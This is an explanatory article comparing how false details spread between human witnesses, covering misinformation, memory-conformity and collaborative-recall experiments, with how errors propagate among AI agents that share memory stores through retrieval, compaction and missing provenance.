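# Social contagion of memory in people and in AI agents that share a memory store

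## How people and AI agents remember

Social contagion of memory occurs when a detail from one person's account of an event enters another person's later memory of it. For example, two people watch a car accident at a corner with a stop sign. When they talk it over, one of them mistakenly mentions a yield sign. Some days later, the other remembers seeing a yield sign and reports it.

Something similar can happen among AI agents. An agent here is a program built around a large language model, a system that reads and produces text. It carries out a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Agents often work in groups, where they send each other messages and keep notes, and in some systems they share a single collection of notes that they all read and write. If one agent writes down something false, another may read it later and act on it. Among both people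 and agents, one participant's error can become something everyone treats as known. How this happens depends on how they remember, which is quite different for people and agents.

### Recall as reconstruction

People retain fragments of an event and fill the gaps with general knowledge, mostly without noticing. According to *State-Dependent Memory*, this starts while they are still taking the event in, when they leave some things out and infer others. In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell give an example from a 1981 experiment by W. F. Brewer and J. C. Treyens. People who had waited briefly in an office were likely to remember books, which are expected in an office but were absent from this one, and to forget a skull that was there.

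The psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people construct memories far more than they reproduce them. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, reviews later work that treats this as mostly a good thing, because a memory condensed from several similar occasions can guide a person better than an exact copy of one of them. Reconstruction also does not have to mean error. *Why might animals remember?* cautions that even if experimenters can reliably induce mistakes in a laboratory, this does not show that memory is a poor guide in normal circumstances.

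The best-known way to induce memory errors is to give people misleading information about an event they have witnessed. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the misinformation effect. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw the car stopped at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. All of them then filled in a questionnaire that included a question about whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or, in the other version, at the yield sign). For 100 students, this question named the wrong sign. After twenty minutes on an unrelated task, the students were shown pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair.

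The correct slide was picked by 75 percent of the students whose question had named the right sign, but by only 41 percent of the misled students. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the misled students did somewhat worse than people with no memory of the sign would have, which ordinary forgetting cannot explain.

Loftus and colleagues also tested whether the students had remembered the sign correctly and simply gone along with the questionnaire. They ran the procedure with 90 more people, told them afterwards what the study was about, and asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 people who had been misled and had then picked the wrong slide, only two now said they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is decent but not conclusive evidence against mere compliance, because anyone giving that answer had to contradict a choice they had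 made minutes before.

A recent replication suggests that compliance plays some part. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, showed participants a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and misled some of them with statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than a control group. When participants had four options instead of two and bet points on their confidence, the effect shrank but did not vanish. So some apparent changes in memory are decisions about what to report. This also matters for memory conformity, in which another person's account of an event changes what someone reports remembering about it, because the report can change while the underlying memory stays the same.

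There is little doubt that the misinformation effect exists. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and finds a substantial average loss of accuracy, about 0.74 standard deviations. The results varied so widely across studies that the review suggests treating the effect as a family of related phenomena instead of a single one.

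### Judging where a memory came from

People can mistake a word in a questionnaire for something they saw on a slide. The usual explanation is an error in source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from, such as whether one saw it, heard it from someone, or inferred it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argued that people make this judgment from the qualities of the experience of remembering, rather than from a label stored with the memory.

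*Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and so concludes that it came from the radio and not from television. People use similar reasoning to tell real events from imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about what was seen, where and when, whereas memories of imagined events retain more of the mental work of imagining.

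These are only tendencies. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, as Johnson and Mitchell point out, and a person who goes by vividness will get their source wrong. Most such judgments are quick, but people can also check more slowly by reasoning from other things they know. For example, someone who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town that week. People are more likely to check this way when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they make more errors when their attention is divided, when time is short, or when the possible sources resemble each other. On this account, the same process produces both accurate and mistaken attributions.

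The Datsun experiment fits the account well. A student who reads about a car at a yield sign may well picture the scene, and later remember a red car at a yield sign without anything to show where the sign came from. In a further experiment with 648 students, the misleading question did more harm when it came after a delay, just before the test, than when it came straight after the slides. Within two days, students whose questionnaire mentioned no sign were doing no better than guessing. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, suggest that as the original memory weakens, people become less able to notice that the new information contradicts it.

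### How an agent keeps information

A language model works on the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools have returned. It has a size limit, which for some current models is a million tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an agent with the usual design resets when a task ends and loses what it found out during the task.

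*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a long context provides no storage from one session to the next, and no way to pick out the relevant items from months of history. Developers therefore let agents keep notes outside the model. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets the company's model, Claude, create, read, edit and delete files in a directory that lasts between sessions. Claude requests each operation, and the developer's software carries it out. When the tool is on, Claude automatically receives an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. In one sample from the documentation, a user asks Claude to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers email follow-ups. Claude can then read this from the file in a later session.

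When an agent has too many notes to read, it has to search them, which is called retrieval. Retrieval generally works in one of two ways. The software can look for entries that share words with the query, or it can convert the query and every entry into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and return the closest entries. The memory system in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods and merges the results, scoring each entry by how high it ranked in each search. None of these steps checks whether an entry is true, so a false note that closely matches the query will rank above a true note that matches it loosely. Ding and colleagues describe a related hazard, in which a summary written months ago prevails over fresh evidence because the search favours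 it.

A long conversation may also outgrow the context window. The common remedy is compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), when the conversation reaches a set length, the software sends the whole history to the model with a standing request for a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. Codex, a coding agent that works this way, warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

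According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact figures, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keep the general point. For example, a summary may say that a drug acts on several related proteins but omit the measurements of how strongly it acts on each. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds that compaction hardly changes agents' scores on their tasks. In real users' sessions, however, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build. A remark such as "nobody has confirmed this" resembles the material that tends to be dropped, so a summary may well keep a claim and lose the doubt attached to it.

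### What a note loses without its origin

Provenance is the recorded origin of a stored claim. Suppose an agent's file contains only the line "Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups". The customer may have said so, a salesperson may have guessed it, or an agent may have inferred it from two emails that got quick replies or copied it from another agent that had inferred it. The line is the same in every case, so a reader cannot tell where the claim came from.

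*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent should treat something it observed first-hand differently from a claim that an untrusted agent reported to it. It can do so only if whoever wrote the note recorded which of the two it was. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what such a record should contain, including the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence and any later rewording or merging. Without this record, anyone who checks the note later can examine only its content. If the note says that Acme Corp likes email, for example, they can judge whether that is plausible, but they can't tell what reason anyone had to think so.

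Jin and colleagues argue that when agents store their history as plain text, observed evidence gets mixed with inference, and they describe the result as a source-monitoring error, a term from psychology. Their own system separately stores the original wording, the cues that help a search, and the claims drawn from the wording. Each claim must link to a passage that supports it, and only claims may be used as facts. On a test of questions about very long conversations, the system scored 48.3 out of 100, against 40.7 for the next best system. On questions that required resolving a contradiction, the scores were 32.3 and 20.6. The system also has its own way of searching and ranking entries, so the higher scores cannot be credited entirely to its record of origins. A claim with a supporting passage can still be false, because the link only shows that somebody said it.

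The presence of sound or the absence of pictures in a memory can help a person work out where it came from. An agent reading an unlabelled note has less to go on, because a line of text about something witnessed can look exactly like one about something overheard. Developers can, however, add a label to a note, which nobody can do for a human memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a service for running agents that keep notes between sessions, has a log that shows developers which agent and session a memory came from. Knowing which agent wrote a note doesn't establish whether that agent saw the thing, inferred it or took it on trust.

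### Three arrangements of agent memory

How far a claim can travel depends on where agents keep what they learn. There are three basic arrangements:

```
Talk only             agent A <-- messages --> agent B

Talk and              agent A <-- messages --> agent B
private memory           |                        |
                      A's notes                B's notes

Shared memory store   agent A <--> one store <--> agent B
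                           (both read and write)
```

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) compared all three, along with a mixture of private and shared notes, in *PiSAs*, a set of tests for privacy leaks among agents that serve several users at once.

When agents only exchange messages, agent B learns of agent A's claim from A's message and can use it while that message stays in B's context window.

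Private memory, meaning stored notes that only one agent reads and writes, makes the claim last longer. Information still moves between agents only through messages, as *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) explains, but B can write down what A said and use it long after the conversation. In the version that Gupta and colleagues tested, each agent decided what to retain, and its prompt contained only the most recent message from another agent. B's only record of A's earlier remarks is therefore its own summary of them. If A was wrong, someone has to correct B and everyone B has told.

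A shared memory store is a file or database outside the models that several agents read and write. With one, A and B don't need to message each other. A writes the claim once, and any agent with access can find it, including agents that start work months later. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) gives the example of MetaGPT, where agents with different roles publish their intermediate results to a common pool and each takes what its role requires. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early systems mostly relied on separate memories and messages, which led to repeated work and fragmented knowledge, so designers introduced shared stores to fix these problems.

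Many real systems mix these arrangements. Anthropic describes a company-wide store that agents can read but not change, alongside stores for individual users that agents can both read and write. Making the company-wide store read-only stops an agent from adding its own mistakes to the company's shared notes. Write access has clear benefits. Agents at Netflix, for instance, carry corrections that a person made mid-conversation into later sessions. But a mistake can carry over in the same way, and it may become an established memory, a stored claim that agents use as fact with no remaining sign that nobody ever verified it.

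## How one person's error enters another person's memory

Three employees were at work when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the Oklahoma City bombing. At first, two of them thought McVeigh had been alone. The third remembered an accomplice and was more confident than the other two. After they talked about it, all three believed there had been an accomplice. The FBI now thinks this person was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day. Wright, Memon and colleagues use the case in *When Eyewitnesses Talk* to show how an error can spread among witnesses. They also cite a survey of people who had taken part in police line-ups. Most had seen the crime with others present, and over half of those had talked with the other witnesses.

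Psychologists would call this memory conformity or social contagion of memory. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, though each has become associated with its own kind of experiment. Both terms cover changes in what people report, but it is much harder to tell whether the employees' memories had changed too.

### Two experimental designs

Roediger, Meade and Bergman introduced one of the two main designs in 2001, and *The Social Contagion of Memory* (Numbers, 2011) describes it. A participant and a confederate, who works for the experimenters but poses as another participant, look at pictures of six household scenes. They then take turns recalling items aloud until each has named six from every scene. For three of the scenes, the confederate names two items that were not in the picture. For the bedroom, these were an alarm clock, which most people would expect to find there, and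 cologne, which is less typical. For the other three scenes, the confederate makes no mistakes. Finally, the participant, now alone, writes down the items from each scene, with instructions to include only those they are sure they saw.

The scenes without mistakes are needed because some people will write down "alarm clock" even if nobody has mentioned one. Numbers, Meade and Perga (2014), in *The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability*, measured how often this happens. In their version of the experiment, 72 students saw each picture for 15 seconds, and the confederate was wrong more often for some students than for others. Students whose confederate made no mistakes still falsely recalled 15 percent of the tracked items. When a third of the confederate's items were false, students falsely recalled 38 percent, so the suggestions added about 23 percentage points. The rate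 rose from 23 to 51 percent for typical items and from 6 to 25 percent for less typical ones. People more readily adopt false items that they expect in a scene, but they also adopt items that they would almost never have come up with themselves.

The other design needs no confederate. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime. Each video contained details that the other lacked, but participants in experiments of this kind believe they have watched the same video. The researchers then let only some of the pairs discuss the crime before everyone took a recall test alone. Of the witnesses who had discussed the crime, 71 percent reported details they had picked up in the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

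The 71 percent is a share of people, whereas the 38 percent from the household scenes is a share of items. A witness who adopted one detail and rejected several others counts in full towards the 71 percent, so comparing the two figures does not show that talking about a crime is twice as contagious.

The designs also differ in the partner's role. A confederate introduces false details, while both partners in the two-video design are honest and may describe their own video correctly. A detail becomes an error only when the listener reports having seen it. This is closer to what happens between real witnesses, who often notice different parts of an event, but it gives researchers less control. Davis (2011) points out in *Social Contagion of Memory in Young and Older Adults* that the experimenters have to wait for participants to bring up the critical details, so some people have more chances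 to make errors than others. With a scripted confederate, every participant hears the same errors.

A person does not seem to need a poor memory to adopt someone else's error. In an experiment that Wright, Self and Justice published in 2000, the two members of each pair saw the same picture story of a theft, except that only one of them saw an accomplice. Their initial memories were quite accurate, but Numbers reports that about three-quarters of the pairs showed some conformity after talking.

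### Three explanations

Wright and colleagues give three reasons why a witness might repeat someone else's mistake.

One reason people go along with another person's error is the wish to agree, which psychologists call normative influence. Suppose a friend tells a funny story about something you both lived through, gets a few details wrong, and turns to you for confirmation. You still know what happened, but you nod because the details matter little and it would be rude to correct them.

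Another is trust in the other person's knowledge, or informational influence. You are unsure and the other person seems to know, so you accept what they say. This can be reasonable. Suppose you are 60 percent sure that a car was blue rather than green, and a friend who is right about such things 80 percent of the time says it was green. If your errors and your friend's are independent, the weight for green is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the weight for blue is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Green is now about 73 percent likely, so you ought to change your mind. But if you then tell the police that you saw a green car, you are reporting a conclusion you drew from your friend's account as your own memory.

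The remaining explanation is source confusion, a failure of source monitoring. The detail came from the other person, but you later remember it as something you saw. Of the three explanations, only this one involves a false memory in the ordinary sense.

All three lead to the same wrong answer in front of the partner. They come apart once the partner has left and the experimenter starts asking more pointed questions:

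| Explanation | Private test | Instruction to leave out anything only heard | Question about where the detail came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to agree | Error disappears | Error disappears | Names the partner |
| Trust in the partner | Error remains | Error disappears | Names the partner |
| Source confusion | Error remains | Error remains | Claims to have seen it |

These predictions apply to pure cases. A real witness may move from one case to another, since someone who accepts a claim on trust and then keeps picturing it may come to feel that they remember it.

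### Did the memory change?

People do go along with things they know to be wrong. In a 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, participants picked a culprit from a line-up after a confederate had picked the wrong person. In the easy version, most participants could tell who the culprit was, but they still agreed with the confederate fairly often when they believed the results were only pilot data. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses’ memories* reports that they agreed about half as often when they believed that police and courts would use the results and that the most accurate participants would win money. Wright and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in the difficult version, where participants followed the confederate more when they believed the results mattered. This would make sense if participants were being polite in the easy version and looking for help in the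 difficult one.

But the wish to agree cannot account for most of the errors in the two main designs, because both end with a private test and the errors appear there too. People may also stick to what they have already said aloud so as to look consistent. In 2008, Wright and three co-authors checked this by comparing answers given in secret with answers given in public, and found large conformity effects in both.

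There is also good evidence that trust matters. In a 2007 experiment, Gabbert, Memon and Wright showed pairs of people several pictures and told each person that they had seen a picture for either half or twice as long as their partner. People who thought they had seen a picture for less time were more likely to believe their partner. Skagerberg and Wright asked students to pick a phone thief from a line-up that did not include the thief, then told them how many other people had made the same choice. When the others were supposedly police officers, students became surer of their own memories if most of the officers agreed with them and less sure if few did. When the others were supposedly schoolchildren, their agreement made no difference.

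Confidence can pass between real witnesses in much the same way. After the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando, only one of 16 witnesses at an initial line-up identified the suspect, Barry George. She shared a taxi home with other witnesses, and they discussed the line-up. According to Wright and colleagues, one of these witnesses had been too unsure to pick anyone out, but was 95 percent certain about George after the ride. George was convicted, but was cleared in August 2008.

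The evidence for source confusion comes largely from studies that used household scenes. In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory*, Meade and Roediger (2002) warned participants that the confederate's answers might give them false memories, but the effect persisted. They also asked participants whether each item had come from the scene, the confederate, both, or neither. When participants had reported an item suggested by the confederate, they usually said it had come from the scene or from both, rather than from the confederate alone.

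Bodner, Musch and Azad (2009), in *Reevaluating the potency of the memory conformity effect*, got quite a different result with a crime video. Participants watched one version of the video, then learned about details missing from it by discussing the crime with someone, reading another participant's report, or watching the other version. All three groups often reported these details, but when asked where the details came from, they mostly gave the true source. In a further experiment, the researchers discouraged people from including details they remembered only from the second source, which substantially reduced the effect. Many participants seem to have reported what they knew about the crime without being confused about where they had learned it.

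In a 2007 experiment by Gabbert, Memon and Wright, participants wrote an account of an event after discussing it with another witness. They then circled anything they remembered hearing from the other witness but did not remember seeing. They circled about half of the mistaken details and claimed to remember the other half from the event itself.

The difference in materials probably explains part of the disagreement. If someone mentions a toaster in a kitchen scene, it is easy to picture there and resembles the things that really were on the counter. A detail of a crime is likely to be more distinctive, and people may more easily recall when someone first mentioned it. No experiment described here directly compares the two kinds of material, so this is only a plausible guess.

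There is also a weakness in the source test that favours the household-scene result. It shows up in the figures that Huff, Davis and Meade (2013), in *The effects of initial testing on false recall and false recognition*, give for a similar experiment. Their participants saw the pictures and then read five recall sheets, which earlier participants had supposedly filled in. Some false items appeared on none of the sheets, some on one and some on four. This is how people who had taken no earlier memory test answered the question about sources:

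| Answer | Item on no sheet | Item on four sheets |
|---|---|---|
| In the scene only | 26% | 21% |
| In the scene and on the sheets | 6% | 43% |
| On the sheets only | 14% | 26% |
| Neither | 54% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in false answers after people read the item on four sheets was in "both"; they were no more likely to say that it was in the scene only. So these people generally knew that others had listed the item, and believed that it had been in the picture as well. They may have had a false memory of seeing it. But someone who trusted the sheets would give the same answer, because if four people correctly remembered the item, it was in the picture. The predictions in the table rest on the assumption that a trusting person would name only the partner, but such a person could answer "both" when that is an option. Saying that a suggested item was in the picture is therefore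 weaker evidence of source confusion than it first appears.

In the household-scene experiments, participants also report how they experience each item they recall. They mark it "remember" if they can recollect something specific about it, or "know" if they can't but are still sure it was there. In the 2014 experiment by Numbers and colleagues, false suggestions raised the rate of "know" answers for the tracked items from 11 to 28 percent, and the rate of "remember" answers from 4 to 11 percent. Participants claimed to recollect something specific in roughly three in ten of the additional errors. In the original 2001 experiment, participants also gave more "know" than "remember" answers for suggested items. A "know" answer could come from trust, or from a vague familiarity that the person attributes to the wrong source.

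The claim that one person's words change another person's memory is therefore too broad. Some people have what they experience as a memory of something they only heard about. Many others have a new belief and know, or could work out, where they got it. The 71 percent in the two-video experiment is the share of people who reported details they had only heard about, not the share who falsely remembered seeing them. The experiments with household scenes also do not show that an old memory was replaced. The bedroom picture had no alarm clock, so people had no memory of one for the confederate's remark to overwrite.

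In 2011, Edelson and colleagues used another design to separate lasting from passing effects. Participants answered questions about a film, answered them again after seeing false answers attributed to their fellow viewers, and answered a third time after learning that those answers had been generated at random. They were still wrong on the last test in about 41 percent of the cases where they had gone along with the group. In the rest, they returned to the right answer, so they can't have lost the original memory.

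*Social Conformity in Autism* describes a later experiment with three tests of the same kind. The paper counts lasting errors as a share of all questions with false answers from other people, including those on which participants had never conformed, so its figure for the control group is lower, at 27 percent. The autistic participants had a similar rate, 28 percent. The researchers also attributed some false answers to a computer algorithm, and these left lasting errors on 19 percent of questions in the control group. The difference between 27 and 19 percent suggests that other people have some additional influence, but the algorithm's answers still caused many lasting errors even though participants had no need to please it.

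### What makes the effect larger or smaller

In the original household-scene experiment, contagion was greater when people saw each picture for 15 seconds than when they saw it for a minute. All three explanations are consistent with this, since someone who remembers the picture poorly has less to check the partner's claim against.

The influence of a new detail also depends on whether it conflicts with what the listener remembers. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Wright (2006) showed the members of each pair slightly different versions of complex scenes and recorded their discussions. Listeners were more likely to be influenced when their partner added something new than when their partner contradicted or left out something they had seen. Drawing on earlier work, Davis suggests that contradictions might do less harm because the listener can notice them. A person who remembers a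 stop sign can reject a claim that it was a yield sign, but a claim about an additional bystander or toaster doesn't conflict with any particular memory.

In the 2006 experiment, the person who began the discussion was the more likely to influence the other. The researchers let the conversations run their natural course, and people who feel sure of what they saw may be quicker to start talking. If so, confidence could explain both who spoke first and who gave way, so the result does not establish that speaking first protects a person's memory.

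In an experiment by Numbers and colleagues, students recalled items with a partner who was a confederate of the experimenters, and the partner's accuracy had little effect on the students' false recall. Students falsely recalled 38 percent of the tracked items when the partner was mostly accurate, 39 percent when two-thirds of the partner's items were false, and 32 percent when all of them were false. The difference between 32 and 38 percent was not reliable. Afterwards, 77 percent of the students with the always-wrong partner said they would work with that person again if $50 depended on the partner's accuracy.

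The students may not have noticed how poor the confederate's memory was, so in a second experiment each of 108 students first scored the confederate on a word list. Some confederates recalled 13 of the 15 words. Others recalled three and added one that was not on the list, and the student had to circle the category "very poor memory". Students with the poor partner later rated that partner as less credible, and far fewer of them wanted to work with the person again. But they adopted about as many false items as students with the good partner, 30 to 33 percent compared with 34 to 36 percent.

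In a third experiment, the practice task was the household-scene task itself, and the poor confederate got nothing right and named six things that were not there. Students then falsely recalled 31 percent of the suggested items from the poor partner and about 40 percent from the good one, but with 114 students the difference was not statistically significant. On the recognition test, where students judged a list of items, the poor partner also seemed to have less influence, but the overall difference was again not significant (p = .069).

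Trust alone doesn't easily explain this, since people who trusted their partner's memory should have stopped doing so. The result also conflicts with the experiments on viewing time and on police officers, where people did take account of who was speaking. This is probably because the researchers in those experiments told participants outright how well placed the other person was, whereas the students had to work it out themselves and then apply it to each item as it came up. Similarly, in research by Jaeger and colleagues, which Numbers and colleagues discuss, people treated answers from an unreliable source as generally informative, especially when they were unsure of their own.

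People seem to use a partner's age as a cue without being prompted. Davis compared young and older confederates and found that participants adopted fewer suggestions from the older ones in free recall. Young participants appeared to discount what an older partner said, while older participants appeared to pay less attention to it.

Repetition makes false recall much more likely. Participants in the experiment by Huff and colleagues falsely recalled 6 percent of the items that appeared on no recall sheet, 15 percent of those on one sheet and 40 percent of those on four. Typical items are normally falsely recalled more often than less typical ones, but when items appeared on four sheets the rates were nearly equal, at 40 and 39 percent. Each sheet supposedly came from a different person, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading an item four times from the effect of getting it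 from four people.

Huff and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an earlier memory test protects people, so half of the participants wrote down what they remembered before they saw the sheets. In some previous experiments, an early test had reduced the harm from misleading information, but in others it had made people more suggestible, perhaps because it drew their attention to the details that the misinformation then changed.

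The early test made no overall difference to how many false items people later wrote down, but it did help when the researchers asked where each item had come from. People who had taken the early test said that 37 percent of the false items had been in the pictures, compared with 48 percent for the others. The early test did not reduce false recall partly because people had already written down some of the plausible items on it, before anyone suggested them, and then repeated those mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers marked the early answers as right or wrong, which largely stopped this repetition. Recall of false items still did not differ reliably between the groups, and the advantage on the source question was almost the same, at 34 against 45 percent. In a third experiment, participants went straight to the source question. After four sheets, those who had taken an early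 test said that 42 percent of the false items had been in the pictures, compared with 67 percent for those who had not.

An early account thus seems to help people judge where a detail came from when someone asks them, but they may still write the detail down if nobody asks.

### Warnings, and partners that are not human

A warning can have a similar limitation. Numbers and colleagues note that explicit warnings from the experimenter have usually reduced false memories, even when the warnings did not match the partner's actual accuracy. This suggests that a warning makes people more cautious in general but does not help them tell true suggestions from false ones. Bodner and colleagues gave a more specific instruction, telling people to report only what they had seen. Such an instruction works for people who know where their information came from, but should do little for those who sincerely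 remember seeing something they were only told about.

Experimenters disagree about whether the partner's physical presence matters. Meade and Roediger compared a confederate in the room with a simulated one, and found that people were more likely to accept errors from the one in the room on the test of recognition and sources. Bodner and colleagues, however, found that discussing a crime with someone had no more effect than reading that person's report. Davis notes that the readers in Bodner's experiment came to the laboratory in pairs, while nobody met Meade and Roediger's simulated confederate, so the readers may also have had a definite person in mind.

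The partner can also be a robot. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023) reports two experiments, with 120 people in total, in which a social robot occasionally gave participants wrong information before a test of their memory for words. The words carried no particular emotion or value that might have made them memorable. The robot had as much influence as human partners, and 77 percent of the words it had wrongly supplied became false memories. Although that rate is high, participants might have falsely remembered some of these words without the robot. In the first experiment by Huff and colleagues, for example, participants placed 28 percent of the false items in the pictures when nobody had suggested them.

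The robot also warned people about its own errors. A single warning at the start did not reduce the contagion. In another version, the robot expressed reservations about specific items relatively often. Participants became more cautious overall, but many later remembered those items as true even though they had heard the robot's doubts at the same time. Huang and colleagues recommend that designers of conversational agents have them avoid giving uncertain information, or at least have them warn people frequently. Their results support the first suggestion much better than the second.

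## What happens to errors when groups recall together

In the household-scene experiments, the partner made mistakes on purpose and nobody corrected them. In an ordinary group, people can correct each other. If someone at a family dinner says the holiday cottage had a piano, the others may come to remember a piano, but one of them may also point out that it was in a different house.

Psychologists study how groups remember with collaborative recall, in which several people learn the same material separately and then try to remember it together. A group's correct answers and mistakes are easy to count, but it is harder to say what the same people would have remembered if they had never talked.

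### Measuring what a group loses

For this comparison, researchers use a nominal group. Its members recall alone, and the researchers then pool their answers, counting each item once. Suppose three people study a list of ten words and write down what they remember:

| Person | Words from the list | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | anchor, bread, candle, drum | |
| Bilal | bread, drum, engine, fox, glove | lamp |
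| Carla | anchor, fox, hammer, island | |

Working alone, the three people gave 13 correct answers in total, but four repeat a word that someone else had, so the nominal group scores nine out of ten. Suppose three other people study the same list and recall seven words together. That is more than Bilal, who recalled the most of anyone working alone, but two fewer than the nominal group. Psychologists call this shortfall collaborative inhibition. Guynn (2024) points out in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups* that it means something about remembering in a group impairs the individual members.

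Bilal's "lamp" was not on the list. It stays in the nominal group's answers as an error, because nobody was there to question it.

In *Consensus collaboration enhances group and individual recall accuracy*, Harris, Barnier and Sutton (2012) showed 135 students 45 words each and had them write down alone what they remembered. The average student recalled 42 percent of the words, and the pooled answers of three students covered 78 percent. If each student's memory were unrelated to the others', the pooled figure would be 1 − 0.58³, or about 80 percent. So the students mostly did not remember the same words and had a lot to gain from putting their memories together.

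A third of the students then recalled the list in groups of three by taking turns, without discussion. Another third also worked in threes but could write down a word only if all three agreed that they remembered seeing it. The rest worked alone again as nominal groups. Finally, everyone recalled the list alone once more.

| | Nominal groups | Turn-taking | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words the group recalled | 75% | 66% | 59% |
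| Group's answers that were wrong | 5.5% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Words each person later recalled alone | 39% | 46% | 47% |
| Each person's later answers that were wrong | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Later answers pooled in threes | 75% | 72% | 72% |

Both kinds of collaborating group recalled fewer words than the nominal groups, but only the consensus groups made fewer mistakes.

### Why groups recall less

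The leading explanation for the shortfall in group recall is the retrieval strategy disruption hypothesis, which Basden, Basden, Bryner and Thomas proposed in 1997. Weldon and Bellinger published one of the early demonstrations of the shortfall that same year. Harris and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Weldon, Blair and Huebsch as evidence against the idea that groups recall less because their members make less effort.

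According to this hypothesis, people organise material in their own way as they learn it. Ana may have linked "anchor" with "island", while Carla linked "anchor" with "hammer" because both are made of metal. Someone who recalls alone can follow these links from one word to the next. In a group, other people call out words in a different order, which makes it harder for each person to follow their own links. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* connects this to a similar effect in individuals, who recall the rest of a list less well after seeing part of it.

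Harris and colleagues review some good tests that the hypothesis has passed. Collaborative inhibition disappeared when each member was responsible for a different category of words, when the whole group had to go through the list category by category, and when members could not see or hear each other's answers. Laziness would not explain the last result, since these people were still working as a group and could have left the effort to others.

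Marion and Thorley (2016), in *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*, combined 75 results from 64 studies and found that collaborative inhibition was robust. It was greater in larger groups, among people who didn't know each other, and in free-flowing discussion than in turn-taking. They counted this last finding in favour of the hypothesis. Harris and colleagues, however, had used the same hypothesis to predict that turn-taking would be more disruptive, because people who can say only one word per turn can't recall words in their own order. Since researchers have used the hypothesis to predict opposite results, neither result supports it much.

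Groups do not always lose information by recalling together. In a 2009 experiment by Meade, Nokes and Morrow, cited by Harris and colleagues, expert pilots recalled more together than their pooled individual answers would have given. Pilots have to communicate well to do their job, and they probably also organise information about flying in similar ways.

### Removing errors and adding them

Psychologists call it error pruning when members of a group remove each other's mistakes. *How collaboration reduces memory errors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined 64 samples with 6,225 participants and found that error pruning occurs reliably. On average, collaborating groups made 0.74 standard deviations fewer errors than nominal groups, but they also gave 0.71 standard deviations fewer correct answers.

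These two figures are so similar that groups might just be saying less of everything, perhaps because people keep doubtful items to themselves to avoid looking foolish. To check, Harris and colleagues counted every word anyone mentioned in the recordings of their consensus groups, including words the group then rejected. By this count, the groups' error rate was 4.2 percent, no longer reliably different from that of the others. So the members had voiced about as many false words as anyone else, and the groups had rejected them during discussion.

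On average, a consensus group mentioned about 29 correct words and 1.3 wrong ones, but wrote down only about 26 correct words and 0.4 wrong ones. The groups rejected roughly two-thirds of the wrong words but only a tenth of the correct ones. This is better than the general caution that warnings seem to produce, since the groups could to some extent tell true items from false ones. But because they mentioned so many more correct words than wrong ones, they left out about three correct words for every wrong word they removed. That may be a good result for witnesses to a crime but a poor one for friends trying to list everyone who came to a party.

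Error pruning depends on discussion. Sun and colleagues found large reductions in error when groups discussed freely (0.77 standard deviations) or had to reach a consensus (0.90), and none when members took turns (−0.05). In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, 42 percent of the consensus members said they had been checking whether the others were right. Among those taking turns, 13 percent said this and 78 percent said they had been thinking about what to say next. Turn-taking may also cause errors, because each person is under pressure to come up with something. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from this pressure and how much from the lack of discussion.

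People recalling together sometimes correct themselves without anyone objecting. Sun and colleagues describe a 2008 study of conversations by Ross and others, in which people withdrew suggestions they were unsure of even when their partner was willing to keep them. Most of the withdrawn suggestions were wrong. Saying something aloud to others may be enough to make people reconsider whether they really remember it.

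Groups are much worse at removing errors that experimenters deliberately induce than errors that people make spontaneously. *A meta-analytic investigation into the factors moderating the number of errors* (2023), a University of Adelaide thesis, reports that collaborative groups made fewer spontaneous errors than nominal groups, by 0.80 standard deviations. For induced errors, the reduction was 0.26 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

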